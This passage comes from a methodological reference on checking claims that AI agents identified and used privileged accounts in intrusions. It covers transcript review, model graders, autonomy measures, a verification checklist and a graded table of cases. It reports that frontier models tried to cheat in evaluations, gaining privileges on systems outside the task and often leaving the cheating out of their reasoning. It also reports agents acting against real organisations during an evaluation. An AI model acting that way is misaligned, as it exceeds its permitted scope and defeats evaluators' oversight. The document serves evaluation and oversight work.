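Unlike a final score, a transcript may show why an agent chose an account. Dubois and colleagues, who include staff of AISI, CAISI and METR, say a standardised approach to analysing such logs "is still missing". They recommend that researchers read some transcripts themselves before automating the search, and look closely at odd cases, such as a success that took suspiciously few steps.

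Keyword searches miss many relevant passages. Dubois and colleagues first looked for refusals with a list of keywords, but the models refused in too many different ways. A search for "administrator" would similarly miss a privileged account that an agent described only as one that "can reset anyone's password".

How much review a claim needs depends on what it asserts. Kirgis and colleagues point out that a few confirmed incidents can be enough to show that a dangerous behaviour occurs, but claims about how often it occurs or what it leads to need carefully checked labels. One well-documented transcript could therefore prove that an agent recognised a privileged account. Showing that it usually recognises them would require counting its correct and incorrect judgements across many runs.

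Most reviewers now use language models to read long transcripts, so the models' judgments need checking too. Kirgis and colleagues argue that looking for one behaviour in a transcript is much easier than carrying out thousands of steps. That is plausible for a clear event, such as a login, but less so for deciding whether an agent understood an account's effective privilege. They recommend comparing the model's labels with human labels on transcripts not used to develop the model's instructions. CAISI's reviewing models became more reliable when it gave them the intended solution, which for a claim about identifying privileged accounts would be the list of those accounts.

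Reviewers must also check which system an account belonged to. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* lists gaining privileges on systems outside the task among the common ways models tried to cheat. A log of such a run could show a real administrator login on a system outside the network under test. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* puts the rate of attempted cheating at 14.1% for GPT-5.4, one of five models AISI tested.

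Models often didn't mention their cheating in their reasoning, so reading the reasoning isn't enough to catch it. AISI reviews transcripts by hand for all its published capability results, and says that to the best of its knowledge none includes successful cheating. This is a good reason to trust its range results more than unreviewed scores, although AISI may have missed some cheating.

*Transect* (2026), which describes a tool for reviewing long agent runs, points out that reviewers depend on the detail in the original records. If the scaffold saved only "found three admin accounts" and discarded the list the agent had read, a reviewer can't tell whether the list contained three admin accounts or thirty.

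### Four ways to measure autonomy

Suppose an agent works on an intrusion for ten hours and takes 1,000 actions. A person spends two minutes approving each of five decisions: which organisation to attack, whether to break in, which account to use, whether to move to another system, and which data to take. The longest gap between approvals is three hours.

| Measure | Result in this invented run | Main weakness |
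|---|---|---|
| Share of actions | 99.5% by the agent | Depends on what counts as one action |
| Share of consequential decisions | 0% by the agent | Depends on which decisions count |
| Human minutes per run | 10 | Leaves out preparation, and a short decision can matter most |
| Longest stretch without intervention | 3 hours | Depends on the agent's speed and can include waiting |

The agent took 1,000 of the 1,005 actions, or 99.5%, but a person made every consequential decision. The percentage also depends on how the scaffold logs actions. If it logged every ten commands as one action, the agent's share would fall to 95.2% (100 out of 105), even though the agent and the person had done exactly the same things.

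The share of decisions is more informative, but it can understate the agent's role. If the agent compares 300 accounts and recommends one, and the person simply agrees, the agent has identified the account even though the person authorised the choice. If the person rejects two recommendations before accepting another, much of the judgement is human. A useful log would therefore record what the agent proposed, what it showed the person, and whether the person changed anything.

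The minutes people spend on an intrusion help estimate the attacker's labour costs if they include time spent building the scaffold, but they don't show whether a person or the agent chose the account.

Anthropic measures how long Claude Code works before it stops or a user interrupts it, and calls this "an imperfect proxy for autonomy". A faster model can finish the same work sooner and so appear less autonomous. The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a repost of Anthropic's study, reports that about one stretch of work in 1,000 lasted longer than roughly 42 minutes. METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete tasks that take a person nearly five hours about half the time. These figures don't conflict, because METR measured how long the tasks take a person, while Anthropic measured how long the agent ran.

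The number of interventions also depends on the user. Among Anthropic's staff, the average fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Anthropic concludes that models can handle more autonomy than people give them. An operator who approves every step may therefore just be cautious, so the approvals don't prove the agent would have failed without them.

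The most useful measure for claims about privileged accounts is the share of account choices that the agent made without a person selecting or correcting them. None of the cases below includes that figure. ATT&CK labels can't supply it either because, as Guru and colleagues point out, the catalogue has no identifiers for attacks in which an AI directs the steps itself.

### A procedure for checking a claim

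These partial standards can be combined into six checks:

1. **State which step is claimed.** Replace "found the admin accounts" with listing, naming, obtaining, confirming or using. If a report supports only one of these, don't assume the others.
2. **Find the ground truth.** Look for a record of who held which rights, and check that it counts effective privilege. Somebody should have written it without relying on the agent's answer, or the agent may be marking its own work.
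3. **Ask who saw the logs.** Separate people who read the original records from people who read a summary. Then check whether they looked at how the agent chose accounts or only at whether the intrusion took place.
4. **Trace repeated citations to their origin.** According to Pangea Research's *Show Your Work*, US intelligence rules tell analysts to cite the most original source that is usable. Ten articles that lead back to one company count as one source.
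5. **Check autonomy.** Find out who set the goal, who proposed the account and who approved its use. Treat a percentage as unexplained until its author says what it counts.
6. **Look for failures and denominators.** A denominator is the total behind a count, such as all runs, all accounts or all names submitted. "Twelve administrators found" could be excellent or poor, depending on how many there were and how many wrong names came with them.

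The table applies these checks to five cases. The grades are this reference's own. "Verified" means somebody checked the result against ground truth, system logs or a second party's records, and "reported" means the result depends on a statement that nobody checked in this way. The GOAD entry refers to Happe and Cito's 2026 runs with Claude Opus 4.7, and the range entry refers to AISI's April tests of Claude Mythos Preview on The Last Ones.

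| Case | Step claimed | Ground truth | Who saw the logs | Human role during the run | Failures and totals | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GOAD run | Using | Lab documentation, incomplete | The researchers | None reported | All three domains in 3 of 5 runs | Use verified in the lab; naming not measured |
| Range run | Using | The range's known steps | AISI | None reported | Finished 3 of 10 attempts | Use verified on the range; naming not measured |
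| GTG-1002 | Naming, then using | None published | Anthropic | Chose targets and approved key stages | Errors "frequent", but no counts | Naming and use reported |
| Hugging Face | Using | The platform's own logs | Both companies; METR and Redwood saw transcripts | None directing the attack | At least half of 17,613 actions failed | Use verified; naming reported for one group of accounts |
| Operation Snowball | Obtaining | None published | Malbear | Set targets and checked in | No overall count | Obtaining reported; naming not shown |

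Some of these grades don't reflect differences in the evidence behind them. On GOAD, the researchers checked their own agent, while AISI tested another organisation's model. At Hugging Face, the grade for naming depends mostly on one agent's check of the storage driver's accounts.

Under Directive 203, analysts should say what would change their judgement. The GOAD grade would be the easiest to change. At the end of each run, researchers could have the agent list every account it considers privileged, with a reason for each, and score the list against the lab's permissions. They could do the same on a cyber range. The GTG-1002 grade could change only if Anthropic published more or let somebody else examine its records.

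### Whether to publish the evidence

The case for publishing logs is strongest where outsiders have already found mistakes. The organisers of SWE-bench, a programming benchmark, make logs of submitted runs public. CAISI notes that when users discovered that agents could look up future versions of the code, other people could measure the effect on earlier scores. Kirgis and colleagues argue that developers ask the public to trust test results without evidence, and that they should release logs by default, with restricted access where necessary.

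Logs of real intrusions are harder to release because they contain other people's secrets. A transcript from Operation Snowball might include patients' names or passwords that still work. Even a list of accounts with the names removed could identify a company to someone who knows how it organises its network. Victims didn't agree to have their intrusions used as test cases, and some might be less willing to share information with investigators if they expected it to be published.

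A live investigation is a good reason to delay disclosure. If a firm reveals which server it has been watching, the attackers can abandon it. This reason usually weakens with time, so a firm that cites it should say when it will reconsider. The risk of helping attackers can last much longer, since a working scaffold or a full set of instructions remains useful to the next group. Indicators of compromise can also help attackers, which may be why Anthropic shared them only privately after the GTG-1002 campaign.

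These objections apply much less to the numbers readers need to judge a claim about accounts. Anthropic could state roughly how many accounts Claude read, how many it called privileged, how many of those labels someone checked, and how many were wrong. It could also say whether the table already marked the administrators. Rounded figures would be very unlikely to identify a victim, and an attacker would learn almost nothing from them about how to break in. If nobody checked the labels, Anthropic could say so.

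Independent reviewers could examine the more sensitive material. Kirgis and colleagues suggest combining anonymised logs with restricted access. Reviewers would need to see each account's rights, but consistent labels such as "Account 17" could replace the names throughout the log. Removing the accounts altogether would protect the victim but destroy the evidence. METR and Redwood had this kind of access at OpenAI, and a future agreement could also cover how the agents chose accounts.

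Organisations have more freedom to publish records of their own tests. After agents in one of its cyber evaluations acted against real people and organisations in July 2026, AISI published its *Incident Report* (2026) with a full technical report. A developer describing how its customers attacked victims has less freedom, and may also want to protect trade secrets or its reputation. Readers usually can't tell which of these reasons explains a missing log, but they can still lower their confidence in the claim because it lacks that evidence, whatever the reason.
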